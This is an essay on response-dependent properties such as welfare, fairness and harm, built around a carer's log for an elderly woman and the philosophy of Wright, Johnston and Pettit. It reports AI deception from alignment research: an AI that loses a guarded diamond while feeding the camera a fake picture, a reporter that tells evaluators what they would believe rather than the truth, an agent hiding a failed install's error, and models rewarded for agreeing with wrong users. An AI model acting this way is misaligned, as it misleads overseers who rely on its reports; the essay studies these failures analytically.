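# Response-Dependent Properties: Welfare, Fairness and Harm Where Human Judgment Partly Makes the Fact

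## Truth, judgment and the properties that mix them

A response-dependent property is one that a thing has at least partly because of how people respond, or would respond, to it. Being funny is an example, since it is hard to call a joke funny if it would never amuse anybody, however well they understood it. Weight is not response-dependent, because a rock would weigh the same if nobody had ever picked it up. Philosophers have used the idea to think about colors and tastes, but the most troublesome cases are evaluative: whether a life is going well for the person living it, whether a division is fair, and whether an act does harm. These seem to have something to do with human responses, yet people also seem able to get them wrong. This matters outside philosophy because much practical work, from inspecting care homes to training AI systems on human ratings, relies on somebody's judgment to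 find out whether things are going well.

A carer looks after Ada, an elderly woman, during the day and keeps a log. In the evening, Ada's daughter reads the log and rates the carer's work from one to five. One Tuesday the carer writes only that Ada ate lunch and had a quiet afternoon by the window, and the daughter gives a four.

Ada's daughter believes that Ada ate lunch, but she could be wrong. The carer might have poured the soup down the sink and recorded the meal anyway, in which case Ada did not eat, whatever her daughter or Ada herself (whose memory is poor) believes. It is less obvious what the daughter could be right or wrong about if she believes the afternoon went well for Ada. Ada may have watched the street and enjoyed it, or she may have sat quietly because she had given up asking to telephone her friend. The chair, the window and the soup could be the same in both versions.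 The versions differ in how the afternoon was for Ada, or in what she wanted from it, and some response of hers is probably part of what determines whether it went well.

A *property* is a feature that a thing has or lacks, and a *concept* is the idea people use to identify that feature. All concepts come from people, but properties need not. People invented the concept of lunch and could have drawn the line between lunch and a snack somewhere else, but given that line, whether Ada ate lunch depends on what she swallowed and when. The *subject* is the person whose welfare, treatment or harm is in question, here Ada. The *overseer* is the person who rates the outcome, here the daughter. If Ada filled in the form herself, she would be both.

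The rating of four out of five is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the property that matters. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) gives the standard school example, in which test scores stand in for quality of education. Once the scores become a target, teachers teach to the test and the link between scores and quality weakens. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* traces the gap to ordinary constraints. Whoever designs a proxy has limited time and money, and long-run outcomes arrive too late to count. Journal editors, for example, cannot know whether a finding will replicate before they accept it. The daughter likewise reads for two minutes and cannot see next month's effects, and a carer who knows where the rating comes from has a reason to put effort into the log. None of this depends on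 response-dependence, since the log is also a proxy for the lunch.

### The diamond and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses a thought experiment to separate what is true from what a person would conclude. An AI operates the machinery that protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The AI contains a predictor, a model trained to predict what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions. People judge whether the outcomes in predicted videos are good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. The system then searches for the actions whose predicted video scores best. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. Some keep the diamond on its pedestal, but others score just as well even though they lose the diamond and leave a convincing fake or feed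 the camera a false picture.

To predict what a doctored camera will show, though, the predictor's internal state must somehow include the information that the camera no longer shows the room. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider attaching a *reporter*, an extra component that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on scenes where a person watching can be confident of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

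Two quite different reporters fit that training. The *direct translator* takes the predictor's own information about the diamond and converts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, for instance, the translator finds the point that holds the diamond and outputs "inside the vault" or "in the robber's pack". The *human simulator* makes no use of that information. It takes the predicted video and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and outputs that. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which came out of a contest for solutions, set the two side by side in a pair of worlds that look identical on camera:

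| What happened | What the camera shows | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief took it and hacked the camera | Diamond | Yes | No |

The training set contains only easy scenes, where the person's conclusion is correct, so both reporters give the same answers and receive the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). If the people labeling the scenes make even occasional mistakes, the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator because it reproduces them. The contest drew 197 proposals for making training favor the translator, and the Alignment Research Center published counterexamples to all the main families of proposals, some of them based on openly pessimistic assumptions about how the predictor works.

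Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, later proved theorems about this worry. Let $Y$ be the fact in question and $a$ the system's answer. The answer is truthful if $a = Y$. It is honest if $a$ is the value the system finds most probable, $\arg\max_y \Pr_A(Y=y \mid o_A)$, where $\Pr_A$ stands for the system's beliefs and $o_A$ for what it observes. An *evaluation simulator*, their more general name for the human simulator, instead gives the evaluator's best guess, $\arg\max_y \Pr(Y=y \mid o_E)$, where $o_E$ is what the evaluator observes. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn, then every system capable enough to stay optimal as circumstances change will be the evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, feedback on behavior alone still cannot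 guarantee an honest system. This second result does not give the probability of ending up with the simulator, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the system.

The same applies to Ada's lunch. If we train a reporter on the daughter's answers from days when the log was accurate, the translator and the simulator will give the same answers until someone pours the soup down the sink.

### Where the distinction blurs

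If both reporters are asked whether Ada's afternoon went well, the simulator's task is no harder than before, because the daughter, having read the log, would say yes. The translator's task has become unclear, because it has to find the relevant fact in the predictor's information and convert it, and nobody has specified which fact that is.

Christiano and colleagues picked questions that avoid this. They call the facts about the vault "not philosophically fraught" and place the question of how good an action's consequences are well outside the narrow kind of elicitation they study. For that question, they sketch a procedure in which people delegate the evaluation to later versions of themselves. Friedl and colleagues similarly assume that each question refers unambiguously to a variable in a language the developers and the system share, and their definitions apply only when there is a $Y$.

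The diamond case has gray areas too. Christiano and colleagues mention a robber who, over many years, replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with other carbon atoms, which may not count as robbery. But a property can have a blurry boundary without depending on anyone's response. However one settles the atom case, the owner's feelings about the diamond don't help determine where it is, whereas Ada's feelings about her afternoon may well help determine how it went.

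They also argue that the restriction matters little, because nobody needs verdicts on borderline cases if the world is going in a good direction. By the time it is ambiguous whether people are alive, healthy or happy, they say, something has already gone wrong. This is fairly persuasive about catastrophes but much less so about ordinary days. Ada's daughter, for example, cannot tell whether Ada had a good afternoon, even though Ada is alive, fed and warm and nobody has tampered with anything.

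The same contrast appears when researchers score AI systems. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tested one method on a target of each kind. They attached to each training example a description of the judge or editorial slant behind it, then gave the trained model a description of a better judge than any in the training data. One experiment used one-digit sums, with a training reward for agreeing with users even when they were wrong. The model endorsed wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, against 47.9% with ordinary training, although the tendency persisted in three of the nine runs. The other experiment used politically slanted articles, and the model scored 64.8% for even-handedness, against 49.8%. The sums can be checked by arithmetic, but even-handedness was judged by another language model, which Harris and colleagues warn may have favored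 the style of the closely related model that wrote the training articles.

In *EigenBench*, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025) start from the view that no ground truth exists for traits like these. They have language models judge one another's answers against a written set of values, then combine the judgments into a weighted consensus. They check the method against human judges and on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, where it recovers the ranking of the models without access to the correct answers. GPQA's answer key could have shown the consensus to be wrong, whereas a consensus about values can be checked only against the judgments of other judges.

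Fairness and harm mix fact and judgment in different ways. If Ada's daughter and son split the weekend visits two to one, whether that is fair may depend partly on whether they both accept it. If the carer calls Ada "old girl", Ada laughs, but the woman next door would have been upset for days. What people find offensive varies with their age, gender, values and experience, and *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) concludes from this that ordinary accuracy measures suit such questions badly, because the "correct" answer depends on who is judging.

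### Two mistakes

A human rating can be mistaken even when the property being rated depends on a human response, because the rating may not be the response that the property depends on. The daughter's four is a human response to the afternoon, but if a response helps to make the afternoon good, it is probably Ada's enjoyment. The daughter can misjudge that enjoyment just as she can misjudge the soup.

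*Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, an essay that distinguishes several meanings of "objective", uses Sam Harris's theory of morality as an example. The theory rests on the well-being of conscious creatures, and facts about well-being depend on minds but not on anyone's opinion. If the Nazis had won the war and brainwashed everyone into approving of torture, torture would still not have increased average well-being.

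*The Pointers Problem* describes what can happen when a system takes ratings at face value. An AI shows a person pictures from various possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide under way, but the pictures barely show it, and the person ranks that world about level with a peaceful one. When a news photograph does show mass graves, the person ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that the person prefers massacres to stay out of the news. *The pointers problem distilled* describes the resulting rule as roughly that suffering is fine so long as the human cannot see it. Hardly anybody holds that value. People want strangers to actually be happy, not just appear so, including strangers they will never hear of.

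Collecting more ratings does not remove the problem. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that human preferences are evidence relevant to alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values) but not its final standard, and that a single moderate answer can conceal groups of people with incompatible values. If the daughter gives the day a five and her brother gives it a one, the average of three matches neither rating and may have little to do with how the day went for Ada.

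The mistake is harder to spot when the subject does the rating. If Ada herself gives the afternoon a four, few people would overrule her lightly. But her rating, written at nine in the evening, is a report on an afternoon she may not remember well, and she may have meant it as a kindness to the carer.

The opposite mistake is to treat the property as a fact to which people are irrelevant. The motive is respectable. In the vault, a good reporter's answers don't depend on what an onlooker would think, so it is natural to look for welfare's equivalent of the diamond, such as calories eaten or heart rate. Such measurements also avoid the risk that a daughter is too generous or a carer lies. But Ada might produce the same readings all afternoon whether she was contented or resigned, and if one of those afternoons went better for her, the readings would not show the difference. *The Pointers Problem*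 gives the corresponding case of a smiling face that may really be a rictus grin. It also claims that people's values make sense only within their own models of the world, which may contain things that do not exist. Somebody who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, and merely believing that they are would not be enough. Even a complete physical inventory of the world would contain nothing for that wish to be about.

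This mistake could do damage in engineering too. Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed penalizing a reporter if its inner workings were useful for predicting what humans believe or do, since the human simulator has to model people and the translator supposedly does not. (The proposals failed for another reason: training could produce a scrambled simulator that hides the resemblance.) The idea is sensible for questions about a diamond, but a correct answer about Ada's afternoon may require a detailed model of Ada's mind. A penalty too crude to distinguish her mind from her daughter's would then penalize the reporter that answered correctly. Avoiding both mistakes requires specifying whose response matters, which response it is and under what conditions it counts. Philosophers express such claims with the *basic equation*, which says that something has a property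 if and only if specified people would respond to it in a specified way under specified conditions.

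## How a response can help make something the case

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love every pious act and no others. They disagree about why those acts are pious. Socrates thinks the gods love the acts because they are pious, so something about the act itself makes it pious and the gods respond to that. Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them. The philosopher Crispin Wright calls this the Euthyphro contrast. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that he treats it as a dispute about the "order of determination". A list of pious acts would not settle the dispute, because both men would write the same list.

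Suppose Ada's afternoons have so far gone well on exactly the days when she enjoyed them. Her enjoyment may have made them go well, or good care may have both made them go well and caused her to enjoy them. Her daughter's records would look the same either way. The two views differ on whether an afternoon went well only when Ada enjoys it without good care, or receives good care but doesn't enjoy it.

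### The basic equation

Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" in 1989. He applied it to concepts that "exhibit a conceptual dependence on or interdependence with concepts of our responses" under specified conditions, as Yates quotes him in *Response-Dependence* (2008). The usual example of a basic equation is the one for red:

$$x \text{ is red} \iff x \text{ would look red to normal observers in normal conditions}$$

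The right-hand side is about what would happen. On this account, a tomato in a closed refrigerator is red because it would look red if somebody took it out into daylight, even if nobody ever does. (Money and popularity, by contrast, depend on what a group of people actually accept or like, as Hindriks argues in *Acceptance-dependence* (2006).) The word "red" appears on both sides, which would be a serious flaw in a definition for someone who didn't know the word. It matters less if the aim is only to describe how being red and looking red are related.

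Johnston (1992), in *How To Speak of The Colors*, gave the idea a stricter form, in which being red is a disposition, or tendency, to look red when viewed, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. A concept is *response-dispositional* if it is a priori that the property it refers to is the disposition to produce response R in subjects S under conditions C. (Something is a priori if people can know it by reflecting on the concepts involved, without doing experiments.) R must involve some mental process, so sweating and digesting do not qualify, and R, S and C cannot be specified simply as "whatever it takes".

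Without that last restriction, everything would be response-dependent. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, imagines "perfect squareness-detectors", hypothetical beings who by definition see all and only square things as square. A tile is then square if and only if these beings would see it as square, but that is true only because of how we defined the beings. Similarly, Ada ate lunch if and only if her daughter would believe so under whatever conditions make the daughter right about lunch, but the daughter's belief did not make it true that Ada ate. Conditions like these make the equation true for any property, so we learn nothing about a particular property by finding that the equation holds for it. Vallentyne proposes allowing only responders who actually exist, or perhaps only human ones.

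### Wright's test

An equation without such tricks could still be true for either Socrates's kind of reason or Euthyphro's, so Wright designed a test to tell the two apart. He takes the relevant response to be a judgment, because he thinks reactions such as nausea and amusement are not rich enough for subjects like morality and politics. The test begins by describing the conditions C under which people normally make their best judgments. For color, the object must be in plain view, fairly close and fairly still, in the light of a cloudy summer noon. The observer must be attentive, lucid and normally sighted, must understand the color word, and must have no doubt that all these conditions hold.

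It also matters where C goes in the equation. Suppose a red chameleon is sitting on a green carpet in the dark. If we turned on the light to get a proper look, the chameleon would turn green. It is therefore false that it would look red in good conditions, and the basic equation wrongly implies that it is not red now. Wright avoids this by moving the conditions to the front, in what he calls a *provisional equation*:

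$$\text{If conditions } C \text{ hold for } S\text{, then } (P \iff S \text{ judges that } P)$$

While the light is off, C does not hold and the equation implies nothing about the chameleon. Johnston prefers to keep the disposition and deny that it amounts to a simple if-then statement. He argues that a glass cup is fragile even if an angel would make it shatterproof the moment it began to fall, and that a chameleon's skin can likewise have a color that it always loses just before anyone sees it. Ada's case may be similar. If her daughter sat down and asked, attentively and without hurry, how the afternoon was going, being asked might cheer Ada up.

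The provisional equation then has to meet four requirements. It must be a priori. The conditions must be substantial, not just "whatever makes S right". They must also be independent of P, so stating them must not assume any facts about which things have the property. Finally, there must be no better explanation of why the equation meets the other requirements than that S's judgments fix the facts.

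Wright argues that red meets all four. Anyone who understands the word knows that red things look red to normal people in decent light. These viewing conditions are defined by light and eyesight, not by the color of the object, and he finds no better explanation of the match between looking red and being red.

Square does not pass the test. A square table looks lopsided from most chairs, so a careful observer has to view it from several positions, and it must not change shape in the meantime. Adding "its shape stays the same" to C would assume that the table has a shape before anyone has judged it, which violates independence. Wright can avoid this problem by having several people look at once from different sides. But people can also check with a ruler whether the table is square, and when the ruler and the eye disagree, we accept the measurement. We know only from experience that careful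 looking generally agrees with measurement, so the equation is not a priori.

Pain fails for a different reason. Someone who has the concept of pain is in pain if and only if she judges that she is, and this equation is plausibly a priori, substantial and independent. But a better explanation for it is that a person with toothache, for example, feels the pain directly and so can hardly be wrong about it. Her judgment does not make the tooth hurt. Whether a dentist's drill is painful does depend on a response, but that response is the feeling, which the judgment only reports. Likewise, if Ada's enjoyment makes her afternoon good, her opinion that she enjoyed it only reports her enjoyment, though usually very accurately.

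Funny is harder to classify. *Wright on rule-following, response-dependence, and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes, lists *humorous* with *fashionable* and *nauseating* among the concepts whose application our responses plausibly determine. To run Wright's test, we might require S to hear the whole joke, know the language, catch the allusions and not be grieving. These conditions are substantial and independent, but two people can meet all of them and still disagree about the joke, which rarely happens with the color of a ripe tomato. We could add that S must have a good sense of humor. But a good sense of humor is presumably one that responds to funny jokes, so this condition assumes the facts that S's judgment is supposed to determine. We could instead claim only that the joke is funny to people like S. Or we could follow what Vallentyne suggests for disagreements about right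 and wrong, and accept a middle category of jokes that are neither funny nor unfunny, which he thinks is tolerable as long as the category stays small.

Funniness raises a problem like the one about pain. A comedian can judge a joke funny at the two-hundredth telling without being amused, which suggests that funniness depends on amusement and that the judgment only reports it. If so, being funny is response-dependent but fails Wright's test, because his test is about judgments. Johnston has a more general worry about relying on judgments, also set out in the lecture notes. A belief that a joke is funny can hardly determine which jokes are funny unless it already has some content, and that seems to require a prior difference between funny jokes and the rest. The worry may not apply to amusement, since babies laugh without having the concept of a joke.

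Wright also applies his test to states of mind and to morals. For intentions, the condition that S must not be deceiving herself is a problem because it comes close to requiring that she be right. Wright removes it from the list of conditions and assumes by default that it is met. If Ada says she intends to telephone her friend, her word settles the matter unless her behavior gives evidence of self-deception.

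Wright has no such remedy for moral qualities. His example is the judgment that a remark was culpably insensitive, which someone might make about the carer's "old girl". The judge must examine the speaker's motives and the foreseeable consequences, make no mistakes of fact or logic, and be a morally suitable person. Who is morally suitable is itself a moral question. This last condition is neither independent nor substantial, and Wright concludes that moral qualities are unlike colors in this respect. Welfare may be easier, since Ada does not obviously need good values to enjoy an afternoon. The difficulty would return, though, if we counted only her enjoyment of worthwhile things.

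### Concepts and properties

Johnston first defined response-dependence as a feature of concepts, but the question about Ada concerns a property. The difference matters because two concepts can pick out the same property. People had the concept of water long before they had the concept of H₂O, but being water and being H₂O are the same property.

Pettit (2005), in *Response-Dependence Theories*, describes two theories that disagree about whether responses are part of what redness is. On the theory that Johnston explored, the concept *red* is response-dependent because redness itself is a disposition to look red. On Pettit's own theory, responses explain only how the word "red" came to name what it names. People learn the word by going on how things look. When they disagree, they blame something such as poor light and discount how things looked then, because they want to be talking about the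 same feature. Favorable conditions are those in which people have no such reason to discount how things look. It is therefore a priori that red things look red in favorable conditions. But the feature itself may be entirely physical, such as a pattern in how surfaces reflect different wavelengths of light.

Pettit suggests that the same may be true of all concepts that people learn from examples rather than from a definition. If so, our most basic concepts are all response-dependent, perhaps including some that we use to say where a diamond is. It would not follow that the diamond's location depends on anybody's responses. Yates finds Pettit's theory interesting but sets it aside, because he thinks that response-dependence in the traditional sense applies to properties, and only to some of them. The claim about properties is the one that matters for welfare, fairness and harm, since it bears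 on whether changing the response would change the fact.

### If everyone's sense of humor changed

Suppose that everybody wakes up tomorrow unable to see anything funny in puns. If being funny is simply being apt to amuse normal people, puns will not be funny tomorrow. Whether the old puns were funny depends on whose amusement we count. If we count the people who were around at the time, the old puns were funny and nothing can take that away from them. If we count whoever is around when the question comes up, then tomorrow it will be correct to say that the old puns never were funny, which sounds wrong. To *rigidify* the equation is to tie it to people as they actually are now:

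$$x \text{ is funny} \iff x \text{ would amuse people as they actually are now, in conditions as they actually are now}$$

On this version puns stay funny whatever happens, and tomorrow's people have merely lost the ability to appreciate them.

Wright rigidifies color, so that colors need not change if everyone goes color-blind. The case for rigidifying seems stronger in ethics. Simon Blackburn points out that if everyone came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, this would not make it permissible but would only mean that everyone had deteriorated. Intuitions about color vary more. Yates accepts that grass would become red if surgery made it look red to all normal people, but he is less sure what to say about values.

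Peter Railton accepts rigidification for *red* but rejects it for *good*. He imagines a future in which humans reproduce by cloning and no longer care about kinship. Ed shares a taxi with Ethan and a stranger called Bill. Ed is Ethan's clone, though neither man knows it, and Ed would find Bill's conversation more fulfilling. It is hard to insist that Ed would be better off talking to Ethan, even if we may feel that he should talk to his relative. Railton compares *good* with *bitter*, since people readily accept that what is bitter to one person may be sweet to another. The comparison seems to suit welfare better than cruelty. Soup is no longer a treat for Ada if she stops liking it, but animals would still suffer if everybody stopped caring about kindness to them.

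Future people can also rigidify "funny" by tying it to their own responses. They will then be right, in their sense of the word, that puns are not funny, and we are right in ours, so we do not disagree. Sean Holland makes this objection to rigidified accounts of morality. He imagines a planet whose inhabitants approve of actions for their good consequences, whereas we approve of actions done from duty. We seem to disagree with them, but on the rigidified account we are only using a word differently. Mark Lebar replies that their different temperament either justifies their judgments or does not. If it does not, their judgments do not threaten ours. If it does, making our responses the standard for everyone would be chauvinistic.

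Vallentyne argues that a rigidified property is no longer response-dependent. He discusses wrongness, but the argument also works for jokes. Suppose the audience is fixed as people are now, and they are amused by features of the jokes, such as wordplay and surprise. Since neither the audience nor its tastes can vary, a joke in any possible situation is funny exactly when it has the features that amuse this audience. So being funny is having those features, and the audience only helped us to find them. Vallentyne compares this with water. People identified water as the clear stuff that they drink and that flows in rivers, but the stuff they identified is H₂O, and it would still be H₂O if nobody drank it. On this view a rigidified property is fully objective, although the concept still refers to responses. Vallentyne applies the same argument to theories that define wrongness by the disapproval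 of an ideal observer, if the observer's dispositions are the same for every action.

The argument assumes, as Vallentyne acknowledges, that any set of features joined by "or" is a property, however miscellaneous, and that two properties that necessarily go together are the same property. Someone who draws finer distinctions between properties can reject this and say that a pun's being funny still consists partly in its relation to us. But Vallentyne seems right that once we rigidify by fixing the responses, no later response, however well informed, makes any difference. A theory meant to make Ada's welfare depend on how she responds would instead tie it to a fixed list of whatever pleased her on one particular day.

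### The missing explanation

Johnston gave an argument against response-dependent accounts of color that helped persuade him to give up his own. People ordinarily think that a tomato is disposed to look red because it is red, and they mean this as an empirical explanation. Johnston holds that if we replace a statement in a true empirical explanation with one that is a priori and necessarily equivalent, the result should not be absurd. If being red and being disposed to look red are equivalent in this way, we can replace one with the other and get "the tomato is disposed to look red because it is disposed to look red", which explains nothing. So either the ordinary explanation is false or the equivalence does not hold, and Johnston rejects the equivalence. Even if he is right, his conclusion is about the concept of red. As Yates notes, the property of being red could still turn out to be the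 disposition, much as water turned out to be H₂O.

Alexander Miller rejects the principle because response-dependence theorists do not claim that the two sides of a basic equation have the same content. Yates doubts that this point helps, since it is hard to see how anyone could know the equation a priori if the contents differed.

Peter Menzies and Pettit accept the principle but think Johnston's explanation is ambiguous. Someone who asks why a tomato is disposed to look red may want to know what about the tomato gives it this disposition, and "because it is disposed to look red" doesn't answer that. But the person may want to know why the tomato looks red when somebody sees it. The same words are then a modest but real answer, rather like saying that a cup broke because it was fragile.

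Yates questions whether even the modest answer is a causal one. If a fragile cup must break when something strikes it in the right way, the fragility and the breaking may not be separate enough for one to cause the other. Johnston (1992) suggests that the rival view, which identifies a color with something physical, has no advantage here. Zinka, a canary, and a color photograph of her both look canary yellow, but because of different physical properties. On the rival view, the color must therefore be a long disjunction of properties (this one, or that one, or another). The disjunction explains Zinka's look only through the particular property her feathers have, and the disposition to look canary yellow explains it in the same indirect way.

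Pettit's own theory avoids the problem. If "red" names a pattern of reflectance, that pattern can cause the tomato to look red in the ordinary way. He adds, citing Jussi Haukioja, that the word can even refer rigidly to such a property. Johnston offered a new version of his argument in 1998, and Haukioja replied that its central explanation is not empirical and only appears to be because of how Johnston sets up the case. If Haukioja is right, the principle does not apply, because it covers only empirical explanations.

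The argument may cause more trouble for some properties than for others. "The fish nauseated her because it was nauseating" hardly sounds like a causal explanation, so we lose no explanation if being nauseating depends on our responses. The lecture notes conclude that no philosophically interesting concept is like this, but welfare may be an exception. It is natural to say that Ada's afternoon went well because she enjoyed it, and rather odd to say that she enjoyed it because it went well. But "Ada was upset because the carer treated her unfairly" sounds like a good explanation, and anyone who thinks the treatment was unfair because it upset her will have to account for that.

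## Whose response counts, and how a rating can miss it

If Ada's enjoyment is part of what makes her afternoon good, the basic equation for her welfare refers to Ada's response, not her daughter's. We can check this by varying the two women's responses separately. If the daughter reads the log after a bad day at work and gives a one instead of a four, Ada's afternoon was still just as good. If Ada had been miserable and the log had stayed the same, the afternoon would have been worse, but the rating would still have been a four.

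The daughter's responses do count toward other things. Her relief at a cheerful log may help make her own evening go well, and if the care agency only wants to know whether families are satisfied, it should measure her satisfaction.

### Three gaps

We can write the welfare of the subject as

$$V = R(s, x, c^*)$$

where $R$ is the response of subject $s$ to outcome $x$, and $c^*$ stands for favorable conditions, such as being calm and knowing the relevant facts. Theories of wellbeing disagree about whether $R$ should be enjoyment, desire or something else, and the formula leaves that open. It also takes Ada as she is and ignores the possibility of changing what she responds to.

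The overseer $o$ has only some evidence $e$ about the outcome, and gives a rating $J(o, e)$. Let $J(o, x)$ be the rating she would give if she had all the relevant facts, and $R(s, x, c)$ the subject's response under the conditions that actually held. The error in the rating then splits into three parts:

$$J(o,e) - V = \underbrace{J(o,e) - J(o,x)}_{\text{evidence gap}} + \underbrace{J(o,x) - R(s,x,c)}_{\text{reading gap}} + \underbrace{R(s,x,c) - R(s,x,c^*)}_{\text{condition gap}}$$

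"All the relevant facts" here means what a perfect recording would show, including Ada's face and everything she said. It does not include direct access to her feelings, because that would eliminate the reading gap by definition.

Suppose the form now runs from 0 to 10. The daughter reads in the log that Ada had a happy afternoon at the window, and gives a 9. If she had watched a recording, she would have seen that Ada hardly spoke for two hours, taken this for boredom and given a 7. Ada was absorbed in some roadworks across the street, and her actual response was an 8. But at three o'clock her friend telephoned, and the carer, who wanted a quiet day, said that Ada was asleep. Ada never found out about the call. If she had, her response to the same afternoon would have been a 4.

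| Gap | Calculation | Size | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 9 − 7 | 2 | Showing the daughter the recording |
| Reading | 7 − 8 | −1 | The daughter understanding Ada's silences |
| Condition | 8 − 4 | 4 | Ada knowing about the call |
| Total | 9 − 4 | 5 | |

Closing one gap can make the rating worse, because the gaps can have opposite signs. If the daughter watches the recording, she gives a 7 and is off by 3. If she then learns to read Ada's silences perfectly, she gives an 8 and is off by 4, because her misreading had offset part of the condition gap. A rating can even be exactly right because large errors cancel, and fixing only one of them would then make it wrong.

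We cannot use the sum to check whether we defined $V$ correctly, because the middle terms cancel whatever they are and the equation holds for any numbers on a common scale. Someone who thinks Ada's afternoon cannot have been made worse by a telephone call she never heard about will set $V$ at 8. The condition gap is then zero, and the daughter's 9 is off by only 1. Someone who thinks welfare has nothing to do with responses can choose another figure for $V$, and the equation will still hold.

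Researchers who train AI systems on human ratings have studied the evidence gap. In one example from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), an AI agent installs a graphics driver and can hide the error message if the installation fails. A person who sees no message has to guess whether the installation worked or the agent hid the failure. The paper measures separately how far people overestimate and underestimate the agent's behavior. It also compares a learning method that assumes the person saw everything with one that models what the person could see.

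### When somebody else does the rating

In dementia research, relatives like Ada's daughter often fill in questionnaires about a patient's quality of life. *Understanding the influence of different proxy perspectives* (Engel, Sokolova and colleagues, 2024) combined 96 studies in which patients and the people around them had used the same questionnaire. The relatives and carers generally gave lower ratings than the patients. Their ratings differed from the patients' by an average of 0.53 standard deviations when they gave their own view, and 0.25 when they answered as they thought the patient would.

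Part of the disagreement may arise because carers and patients are answering different questions. Engel and colleagues cite interviews in which carers compared the patient with the person they used to know, whereas patients compared themselves with their peers. Ada's daughter might see everything Ada feels and still give a lower number because she remembers her mother running a shop. The formula would count that as a reading gap, although the two of them are using the scale differently.

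Only two of the 96 studies asked for both perspectives, so the comparison is mostly between different groups of people. Hutchinson, Khadka and colleagues (2024), in *Examining interrater agreement between self-report and proxy-report responses*, asked relatives of 63 residents in Australian care homes for both their own view of the resident's quality of life and their guess at the resident's answer. On a scale where 1 is full quality of life, the residents' ratings averaged 0.768, the relatives' own views 0.666, and their guesses 0.642, slightly further from the residents' average. But the guesses agreed a little better with the residents' answers person by person (0.557 against 0.507, where 1 is perfect agreement). Asking the daughter to put herself in Ada's place may therefore help her tell a good day from a bad one without removing her general pessimism.

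Strangers judge a person's emotions less accurately when they have less information. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who labeled the emotions in their own posts. Other people and several language models then labeled the same posts. Their agreement with the writers' own labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language models generally did better than the people, and people who shared the writer's age group, gender and race did slightly better than those who did not.

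AI judges can also miss what a particular user wants. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 researchers who were using a tool that writes personalized literature reports, then had language models predict how satisfied each researcher had been. The models never beat the strategy of always guessing the most common answer.

Checking one overseer against another can miss a blind spot they share. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that carry out computer tasks, a language model played the user and rated the results against a full description of what that user needed. Two human raters agreed more with an outside AI judge than with the simulated user, but the simulated user's ratings better separated successful results from failures.

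### When the subject does the rating

If Ada fills in the form herself, at the window, and her number expresses how she is finding the afternoon, her rating and her actual response are both 8. The evidence and reading gaps vanish, and only the condition gap of 4 remains, because she still doesn't know about the call.

If she waits until the evening to give her number, she is reporting an earlier response, and the other two gaps can reappear. Forgetting part of the afternoon creates an evidence gap, and misjudging how much she enjoyed the part she remembers creates a reading gap. In *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, Lucas (2018) adds that people may be unable to translate a feeling into a number on somebody else's scale, or unwilling to answer honestly.

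The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own past experiences comes from a cold-water experiment. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students put one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, each student put the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant. When the students chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 picked the longer one, even though it added half a minute of discomfort.

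The students used a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14 during each trial. At 60 seconds the average ratings were almost the same in both trials (8.44 and 8.34), and during the long trial's extra half minute the average fell by 2.65 points. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, while the other 11 students split almost evenly. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people judge a painful episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and largely neglect how long it lasted. Most of the students knew which trial had been longer but did not use that knowledge. When the experiment was repeated without the dial, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial, so the dial was not responsible for the effect.

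One could object that the students made no mistake and simply cared about how an experience ends. Kahneman and colleagues reply that no student mentioned any advantage of the long trial. They also doubt that anyone would have kept a hand in the water if offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, though they did not test this. But the students also tended to say that the long trial had been less cold at its coldest moment, which was false regardless of how much endings matter.

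The same pattern appears in medicine. Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier study by Redelmeier and Kahneman of colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. Patients rated their pain every minute and judged the whole procedure afterwards. The procedure's length made no significant difference to their overall judgments. The doctor and nurse, who had not seen the patients' ratings, also ignored its length. So even if Ada and her daughter agree about the afternoon, they may be making the same mistake.

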